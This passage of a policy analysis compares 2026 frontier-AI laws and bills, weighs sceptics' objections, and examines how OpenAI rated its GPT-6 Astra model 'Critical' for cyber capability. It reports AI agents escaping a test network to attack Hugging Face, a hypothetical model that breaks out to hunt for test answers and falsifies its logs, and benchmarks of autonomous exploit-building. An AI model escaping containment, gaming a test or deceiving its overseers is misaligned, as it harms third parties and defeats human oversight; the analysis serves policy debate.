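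The auditor assesses whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency. Those requirements let the company choose its own capability thresholds. An auditor could find that a company had tested every model against its thresholds as promised, and would have no duty to report that the thresholds were far too high.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a lower compute threshold than the American laws and imposes heavier duties on developers whose models exceed it. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk based on other evidence,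 such as its abilities or its number of users.

A developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Under the Act, an incident is serious only if it results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, which can happen without physical injury.

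The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories commit to assess risks including loss of control and cyber offence, define risk tiers by capability, and proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They also agree to make first reports of serious incidents within set deadlines, which are two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

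The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, 3 percent of turnover is far more than the American states' $1 million fines.

### The bills in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would write much of the states' approach into federal law and add a power to stop an AI model. Obernolte introduced it with Representative Lori Trahan and four others. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July and referred to two committees that day, and lists no later action.

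The bill divides developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each release and report incidents. "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce.

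These verifiers would have a harder task than the Illinois auditors because they would judge whether the developer's safety measures were good enough. Under the bill's test, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of both. This is the only true risk threshold in the American texts, and it is not expressed as a number.

On the simplest reading, a verifier would multiply the probability of a harm by its cost and compare the result with the model's benefits. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of contributing to an attack costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 3 percent, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet tell a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent chance here, so the verifier's judgement would decide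 the outcome.

The bill also calls capability thresholds "risk thresholds", a confusion found in the press. It would have developers identify them to decide whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". California's legislators, describing the same duty, wrote only "thresholds".

FRONTIER's incident triggers are much wider than the states'. It drops their references to death and bodily injury, so three of its four triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to weights, loss of control, and deception that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer would have 72 hours to report. The bill does not define "loss of control", although many cases would depend on its meaning.

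According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. A developer who disobeyed could have to pay up to $10 million per violation per day.

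"Imminent catastrophic risk" means a present or impending catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the term covers any such chance that exists today, even if the disaster is years away. The sponsors presumably meant something narrower, but a Secretary who wanted to act early could use this wording to do so.

The bill would also displace state laws on frontier AI, and the summary names those of California, New York and Illinois. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to this displacement and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers. Without that channel, the bill is less effective at bringing dangers to light, because much of what Congress heard about AI risk in the autumn came from company employees. SB 53, by contrast, protects employees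 who report such dangers. The objection from industry is that the bill could reveal too much. When the sponsors circulated a draft in June, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned that audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, S. 2938, dated 29 September 2025, would put government testers in charge of a new AI evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a compute threshold, which the bill sets at 10^26 operations, would have to take part.

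Accounts of the bill differ on what the developer must do before release. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a ban on deployment until a model meets safety criteria, which would amount to a licence. Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) describes a duty to submit information before release. MIRI also praises the bill for requiring disclosure of a model's data, weights and architecture. If the sponsor's description is right, a developer could submit all the required information, receive alarming test results and still release the model.

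The bill has the broadest list of dangers. In the U.S. Congress's published text, an "adverse AI incident" includes a loss-of-control scenario, a risk that an adversary will use the system as a weapon, and a threat to critical infrastructure. Legisletter's *S. 2938* adds "scheming behavior", such as deceiving operators or hiding abilities. None of these requires anyone to have been harmed. The programme would start within 90 days, the Energy Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

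### Powers to switch a model off

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Their bill would require developers to maintain the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their models. BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reports that developers would also have to report incidents and that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) says the order could cover models "the government deems too dangerous".

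Responses would range from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown, so an official could respond to a minor incident without turning off a service that millions of people use. Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* adds that the Homeland Security secretary would consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, and that an order could apply to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Because that wording refers to what a system is able to do, the government could act before an incident. The bill would also require developers to preserve forensic records, which investigators need to learn how a failure happened.

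Lieu thinks the government now has to improvise. He pointed out that the Commerce Department had used an export law, "awkwardly" in his view, to temporarily keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from the public.

TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company and supports the idea of such a law, told Computer Weekly that stopping an agent does not remove the footholds it has already gained in someone else's network. An American order also cannot reach foreign models or copies that people run themselves. Marlin sees detection as the bottleneck, because nobody can shut down something they have not noticed. This is a good argument for combining shutdown powers with incident reports, as the bill does. Marlin also warned that a shutdown button at every major AI company would be a target for attackers.

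In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a similar power in May 2026, two months before the American bill. His amendment to the Cybersecurity and Resilience Bill would let the government turn off data centres as well as AI models in a dire emergency. Computer Weekly reports that several other MPs and ControlAI's Andrea Miotti backed the amendment, and that the bill was still going through Parliament in late July.

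Sobel's power applies to data centres, so ministers could stop a model from running in Britain even if its developer refused to cooperate. It would do little about a model running in Virginia, where the Kill Switch Act could reach the developer directly. Computer Weekly describes no graded steps in the British version, and turning off a data centre could disrupt hospitals and banks if they use the same machines.

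The three American bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes them first.

### The definitions compared

The table shows what each main definition measures. "Event" means that something has to happen, and "damage" means that the definition depends on actual or possible injury or loss.

| Law or bill | Term | What it measures | Number | Duty or power |
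|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Frontier model | Compute | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on release; report incidents |
| California, New York, Illinois | Large frontier developer | Compute and revenue | More than $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework; in Illinois, annual audits from 2028 |
| California, New York, Illinois | Catastrophic risk | Possible damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Explain how the company assesses and reduces it |
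| California, New York, Illinois | Critical safety incident | Event, with damage for three of four triggers | Death or bodily injury for two triggers | Report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York, Illinois) |
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities | Capability, presumed from compute | More than 10^25 operations | Test the model, reduce risks, secure it, report incidents |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Event with damage or a breach of rights | None | Report without undue delay |
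| FRONTIER Act | Critical safety incident | Event, with damage for one of four triggers | None for the other three | Report within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act | Acceptable mitigation | Expected benefit against risk | None | Largest developers hire a licensed verifier |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Possible damage | Same casualties and damage as the states | Secretary of Commerce may suspend the model |
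| Hawley–Blumenthal | Advanced AI system | Compute | More than 10^26 operations | Take part in federal evaluation |
| Kill Switch Act | System that "can cause catastrophic harm" | Capability | None reported | Government may order a slowdown or shutdown |
| UK amendment | Emergency | Event or threat | None reported | Government may turn off models and data centres |

Legislators have set numerical thresholds only for computing power, money or casualties. No legislature has written its own list of the hacking or weapons skills that would make a model too dangerous. Compute thresholds also become outdated as training methods improve, because developers can reach the same ability with less computation. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold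 but not lower it.

### A model that gets out and does no lasting damage

Suppose a developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The model finds a hole in the isolated test network, gets onto the internet and enters a software company's server to look for the test's answers. It copies a few files. Engineers notice after six hours and stop it. The software company spends $300,000 checking its systems and finds no lasting damage, and nobody is hurt. (The intrusion at Hugging Face in July was a case of this general kind.)

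California would probably not require an incident report. Nobody stole the weights, the cost is far below $1 billion, and the loss of control injured no one. The remaining trigger, the fourth, is deception. The model did not meet it if it simply used a hole in the network, but may have if it falsified its activity logs so that the engineers would not notice, provided the episode also showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The exception for tests would not apply, because the engineers had designed this one to measure hacking, not to provoke deception.

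The result would be the same in New York and Illinois, whose laws have identical triggers. The developer might still mention the episode in its next quarterly summary of risks from internal use, if it judged the episode to be such a risk and a test counts as "use".

In Europe, the intrusion would not automatically be a serious incident under the Act, though it might be one if the copied files held personal data. A signatory to the Code might have to report the breach within five days if it was serious. The developer could also argue that the Act's duties do not yet apply, because they fall on companies that place models on the European market and this model is still in the laboratory.

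Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would most likely have 72 hours to report a loss of control. Its lawyers could argue that this wasn't one, because many definitions require that nobody can readily stop the system, and the engineers stopped this one on the day it got out. The Under Secretary or a court would have to decide whether six hours counts as "readily". A one-sentence definition in the bill could settle the question.

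The episode also fits the Hawley–Blumenthal list as a loss-of-control scenario, but that bill's main effect would come later, when federal evaluators examined the model before release. Lieu and Moran wrote their bill in response to a similar intrusion and would presumably want a report. A shutdown order would add nothing once the engineers had stopped the model, but a slowdown, the first step of the graded response, might keep the developer from resuming the test before closing the hole.

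So under the only state law then in force, an American developer would probably not have had to report to the authorities an incident like the one that most alarmed Congress in 2026, as long as the model had not tried to deceive the developer.

### Whether reporting limits anything

People who want a pause can object that a developer may comply with all these reporting duties and still build more dangerous models, so the duties wouldn't prevent the disaster Sanders warns of. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company with a lax framework therefore complies as fully as one with a strict framework, and auditors in Illinois will measure each company against the framework it wrote. California's maximum fine is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

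Supporters can answer that disclosure does bind companies a little. A large developer in California must comply with the framework it publishes, so a promise in that framework to halt at some level of capability becomes a legal duty. The company can rewrite the promise, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Still, each company largely chooses its own constraints.

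A government can't impose or defend a limit without evidence. To suspend a model under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to make a written finding and justify it at a hearing. Without incident reports and verifiers' assessments, the Secretary would have little evidence for that finding beyond what the developer had chosen to announce. MIRI likewise values the Hawley–Blumenthal disclosures partly because they would inform later action.

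This answer is stronger the earlier the reports arrive. The state laws mostly require them after someone has been hurt. FRONTIER would require reports of near misses and give an official the power to act on them, so the answer fits that bill much better than SB 53. Even under FRONTIER, it holds only if smaller failures come before any disaster and leave time to respond. If the first serious failure were irreversible, a report 72 hours later would come too late to help.

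## The case that the claims go beyond the evidence

A pause, an audit or a shutdown power is justified only if the danger is real and the remedy fits it. Some sceptics deny the danger, which gives them a reason to oppose every bill. Others accept much of the danger but object to one remedy, usually a ban. A legislator can accept one of these arguments without accepting the others, and each depends on different facts.

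### The record of extreme predictions

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The senior House Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong told Solender that anyone who makes such extreme predictions "usually undermines their credibility".

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) criticizes *AI 2027*, a forecast published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025 that has an ending in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity. Pinker observes that its authors named 2027 as their most likely year, which was about six weeks away when he wrote. But the forecast of extinction has not failed yet, because the killing happens in mid-2030 in the passage he quotes. He also acknowledges that the authors' median dates were later than 2027, which weakens his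 criticism.

A list of failed extinction forecasts proves little, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Forecasts of nearer events are a fairer test, and people who worry about AI have a mixed record on those. Amodei warned in 2025 of an imminent "white-collar bloodbath". A year later *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, could still cite unemployment below 5 percent and rising employment even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Warnings about containment were more accurate. The law professor Kate Klonick, who has little patience with doom talk, grants in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that an agent breaking out and attacking a real third party is "precisely the scenario researchers have warned about for years".

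Franzen (2026) reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Spread evenly, 10 percent over a decade is about 1 percent a year, so a year without extinction would be almost no evidence against the estimate. This makes the forecast hard for sceptics to refute, but also hard for legislators to use, because experience can't correct it in time. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that such probabilities are "too unreliable to inform policy".

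This matters more for a permanent ban, which relies heavily on forecasts of extinction, than for a duty to report intrusions, which have already happened. Even the anonymous Democrat agreed that Congress needs "a better handle" on AI and supported a select committee to study it.

### What limits would cost

On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, said more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific work, raise productivity and lower families' costs. He described AI's benefits as "already tangible" and many of the worst risks as "speculative".

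The tangible benefits come from existing models, but a ban on superintelligence would mostly deprive people of benefits from models that nobody has built, which are predictions just as the harms are. If the broad definition in Sanders and Casar's summary covers Astra, people would also lose benefits they already have. For Castro to be right, the expected gains from future models must exceed the expected harm, and the statement gives no estimate of either.

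The argument is strongest against a permanent ban. If a pause delays a medicine by two years, some patients die waiting. If only a superintelligent system could have found the medicine, a permanent ban means patients never get it. The argument has hardly any force against audits, and ITIF itself wants Congress to strengthen safety research, testing and security work while development continues.

Better evidence that limits can do harm comes from July. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself from an attack, because the Trump administration had made the companies restrict those models' cyber abilities before release as a safeguard against attackers. Hugging Face used Chinese models instead.

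ITIF also objects that China would keep developing AI and gain "a strategic advantage", leaving the underlying risks in place. House Speaker Mike Johnson likewise warned that under a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). This objection holds only if Chinese developers could catch up during an American pause. Kapoor and Narayanan think rival states can match the best models within months, but it is less clear that Chinese developers could keep up that pace without American models. Platformer reported that American officials were looking into accusations that Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones. To the extent that they do, an American pause would slow them as well.

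A lead also offers little protection if the danger is a system nobody can control, because the leading country would probably build it first. The race with China is a poor reason to refuse inspections, which take far less time than a pause. *AI #179 Part 2*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who agrees that America needs to win the race but rejects "pedal to the metal and no guardrails at all".

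### The Trump administration

President Trump largely brushed off the September warnings and said that the country must not fall behind China, according to WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026). Within days he called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies.

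That last claim is the only one anybody can check, and it is partly true. The administration used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, and Klonick writes that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. Officials who considered the whole danger imaginary would have had little reason to take either step. Their conduct makes more sense if Trump was calling the talk of extinction a "hoax" and the administration takes hacking seriously.

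Even if existing powers are enough, someone still has to define their limits. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, whom Klonick cites, thinks export controls already work as a kill switch for frontier models and give companies too little due process. Hawley told Roll Call that he was glad the administration was testing models informally, but he wanted "a little more process around it" so that the tests would continue.

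### Who gains from a dangerous product

Klonick objects to how OpenAI described what happened in July. She writes that the company portrayed its models as so capable and persistent that they clawed their way out of the test environment, but she thinks the evidence points to an ordinary firm that cut corners. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," she writes, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which turned the victim into a customer. Klonick borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to market its products. Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describing human extinction by AI as a story that the industry has imposed.

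The evidence for the July intrusion doesn't rest on the developers' word alone, so a motive to exaggerate isn't enough to discredit it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, and reported the attack to law enforcement, five days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, concedes that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubts that the benefit outweighs the risk of a model that attacks other companies.

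Those five days also weaken a common defence of OpenAI, that a company bent on hype would not report its own failures. By the time OpenAI spoke, the victim had gone public and suspected a frontier laboratory, so the truth might have come out anyway. OpenAI's notice of 7 August about Astra supports that defence better, because the company volunteered it and paused some of its work. A commercial motive explains that less well, though a short delay can be good publicity, and OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks later. Coxon's decision to speak is harder to explain by a commercial motive, because the former Anthropic researcher gave up equity in the company to do so, according to Solender.

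A company about to sell shares gains from looking in control as well as from looking powerful. Anyone who discounts OpenAI's Critical rating because of that motive should also discount its assurance about safeguards, which leaves a strong case for outside checks. Klonick herself argues for such checks. She wants mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their models, liability for harm to third parties and security standards for internal tests. She objects to the kill switch, which is a remedy for the too-powerful machine OpenAI describes and would do little about careless engineering.

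Other critics say that warnings of extinction distract from more immediate harms. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Franzen worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. As an argument about legislation, this holds only if warnings of extinction push such harms off the agenda, which did not happen in the House in September. Days after Coxon's post, Johnson was planning a floor vote on data centres and gave no sign of wanting a broader AI bill. Sanders, the most prominent supporter of a ban, also has a bill to halt the construction of data centres.

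### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton published the sceptics' most developed theory, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies even though both transformed societies. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

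They argue that a new ability takes time to affect the economy because companies first have to turn it into products, reorganise their work around it and deal with regulators. This delay gives institutions time to adjust. The two conclude, in the subtitle of another essay, that "there is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". If they are right, legislators are asking whether AI has crossed a threshold that does not exist. Critics find this view too comfortable. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. This is the argument from motive used against the sceptics, and it is no stronger here.

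A more serious problem, which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their newsletter, is that attackers don't have to reorganise an office. So on misuse they argue from a different premise, that defenders can gain at least as much from a new ability as attackers do. They point to fuzzers, programs that automatically feed unusual inputs into software until something breaks. Fuzzers have for years found flaws at a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Software became safer because defenders had the same tools and deeper access to their own systems.

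The two therefore argue for resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security tests at schools, hospitals and power grids, reward people who report flaws, and guard against biological attacks by improving the screening of orders for synthetic biology products. They consider restrictions on models brittle. Nuclear controls work to a degree because enriched uranium is hard to get, and AI has no equivalent. If freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, restricting the closed models delays access to their capabilities by only months.

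They also propose a scale for how extraordinary an intervention is. An intervention scores higher if it acts on harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The Sanders–Casar ban is clearly precautionary, but Congress would have to pass it in the open. The administration removed Anthropic's models in June by executive action, so Trump's alternative to legislation is more extraordinary on the third criterion.

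The July intrusion doesn't fit the scale well. Kapoor and Narayanan have in mind a criminal who misuses a tool and a company that only built it. OpenAI itself was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and no criminal was directing them, so a rule restricting OpenAI would burden the responsible party. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May, before the intrusion, and none of the essays they list as their most important is devoted to it.

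*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), published in August, addresses another step in the argument for catastrophe, the prospect that AI will soon improve itself. It describes a test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026), that gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help, but they abandoned promising ideas after trying them on poor data, spent less than half of their budget for paid AI use and responded to criticism by adding caveats. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

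If people still have to do part of the research, that part limits how much AI can speed up the whole. If AI did half of the work a hundred times faster, the other half would still take as long as before, so research would go only about twice as fast.

Two papers are a small sample, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit, and the reviewers knew that AI had done the work. The agents also predate Astra's release. The result is also hard to use against the legislators, because an agent with no judgement about research could still be very good at breaking into a hospital's computer systems. Kapoor and Narayanan expect quick progress wherever success is easy to verify, and hacking is such a field because an exploit either works or doesn't.

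*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), compares July's events with the Morris worm of 1988, when a graduate student's experiment got loose and overwhelmed about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. Five weeks later the United States had an official emergency response team with four part-time workers, but building a network of such teams that trusted one another took until about 2005. FAI wants governments to learn from accidents and build up their capacity to respond. It fears that banning whole categories of experiment would stifle progress without making anyone safer, though it admits that institutions don't have two decades to adapt this time.

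So the argument that defenders will adapt holds only if they move much faster than they did after 1988. The backlog of unpatched flaws from Mythos in April is a discouraging early sign, though a count from the day of the announcement doesn't show how quickly the flaws were fixed afterwards.

### Congress before and after the midterms

In mid-September members of Congress disagreed on whether to pass a law and on which one. Johnson thought the warnings about the end of humanity were overstated and said the companies "can self-police". John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no proposal that would get a vote. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules, some of which Congress could then turn into law. Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth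 at their policy lunch on 15 September.

Members who wanted a law disagreed about how strict to make it. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but had not released it. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed light regulation and asked for independent testing. According to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026), OpenAI was the most enthusiastic supporter of that committee's bipartisan talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry regulate itself. In the House, the FRONTIER Act lost the support of some Democrats and safety advocates because it would override state laws on AI development for three years.

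Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will control them from 3 January 2027. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reported that they were planning many AI bills, a sharp change from a Republican-led Congress that had mostly promoted the technology. But more than two weeks after the election, Senate Democrats were still debating how best to set up guardrails quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

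*How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) points out that Trump also keeps his veto. A federal law will therefore need either his signature or enough Republican votes to override him. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive the election but says a federal standard is now possible.

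Voters seem more united than their representatives. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Getting 91 percent to support any actual bill would be harder, because "guardrails" covers both Klonick's audits and Sanders's ban.

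The election changes oversight more than legislation, because Congress can issue subpoenas without the president's signature. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the inquiries that lawmakers have said they will pursue, which cover data centres, surveillance and chips as well as AI companies. On 23 November the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging" investigation of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department. A committee could also subpoena OpenAI's test results for Astra.

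## Does OpenAI's "Critical" rating show a dangerous capability?

Much of the evidence that a committee could subpoena from OpenAI is already public. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, on the day it released the model. It withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into and part of its report on safeguards, but it published enough for an outsider to follow how it got from its definition of "Critical" to its rating.

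### The definition

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI set these levels where it thinks a model could meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's legislators set a far lower threshold of harm for a catastrophe.

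In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. Hardened software has extra layers of protection, so an attacker who finds one flaw usually can't do much with it. A model reaches Critical if it can either develop zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

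Roughly, a High model makes existing kinds of attack more common, while a Critical model opens a route to severe harm that has "no ready precedent". OpenAI worries that a single actor with such a model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself. The company chose the two conditions based on a forecast of what such a model would make possible. Someone who expects defenders to keep up could therefore agree that Astra meets one of the conditions but deny that unprecedented severe harm will follow.

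The definition gives no number for "many" and no standard for "hardened". Those two words turn out to matter more than any test score.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, rates GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship, as High. Less than a month later, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold.

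OpenAI needs less evidence to say it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold than to say the model "meets" it. "Meets" requires OpenAI to show what the model did, while "cannot rule out" requires only results good enough that nobody can confidently say the model falls short. A strong model can easily produce such results, because OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound, since the same model might do more with better tools or more time.

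OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework between the two announcements, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August. Changing the definition in the same month as the verdict would have invited suspicion, but the two conditions that OpenAI applied on 1 September are almost word for word those of April 2025. The evidence about Astra did change that month.

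### A perfect score on old flaws

The most quotable result is Astra's score of 100 percent on ExploitBench. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) collects 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs the code of web pages in Chrome and Edge. V8 is a hard target, and Google pays $10,000 for the first working attack on each of these flaws. The model receives a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. The test therefore measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, but the first condition for Critical also requires the model to find the flaw.

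Lee and Brumley divide the work of exploiting a flaw into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. In May they tested eight publicly available models. These routinely reached the faulty code, but only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the last step, and it did so for one flaw, when running in OpenAI's own coding tool. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not public, reached the last step for 18 of the 41 flaws.

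Less than four months later, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. A flaw counts as fully solved if any one of five attempts succeeds, so Astra may still have failed often. OpenAI also ran the test on its own infrastructure, which makes the jump from 18 to 41 only a rough comparison.

OpenAI warns that the score may be too high, because Astra's training data may have included old flaws and attacks on them. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw OpenAI had given it, then got in by recalling a different published flaw in the same engine. The break-in was real, but this kind of recall doesn't help against a system whose flaws nobody has published.

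Astra scored much lower, 42.4 percent, on a stricter test called ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The test contains 869 known flaws in browser engines, the Linux kernel and other programs. It gives no credit for partial progress, and a judge checks that the model used the intended flaw rather than another way in. Anyone who cites the 100 percent score as proof of near-limitless hacking ability should also cite this result.

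To address the memorization problem, OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control far more often than Sol and used far less text. It also found two zero-days in V8 and used them in its attacks, although the task was to exploit flaws it had been given. Astra can't have remembered the zero-days because nobody had reported them, so they are stronger evidence for the Critical rating than its perfect score on the 41 old flaws, although both results involve only V8.

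### Unknown flaws in real products

OpenAI's experts next tested directly for the first condition. They gave Astra the source code of widely used, hardened products, some common research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself to work in parallel, then told it to break in. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. This rule matters because human researchers who use AI to find flaws normally choose where to look and stop the model from pursuing dead ends.

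OpenAI describes two of these tests. In one, Astra found several unknown flaws in a browser and, after 29 hours, combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the other test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and use one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. An outside attacker would first need some way into that account.

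Astra had the source code in both tests. Attackers also have it when the software is open source, but often they have only the finished program. OpenAI used a separate test, SRE-Bench, to measure how well a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. The test has 262 tasks based on 19 private programs, so memory should not help. Given four attempts at each task, Astra solved 99.2 percent and Sol 68.7 percent. This suggests that closed-source software is less safe from Astra than the two expert-led tests alone would indicate, though breaking into a program takes more than understanding how it works.

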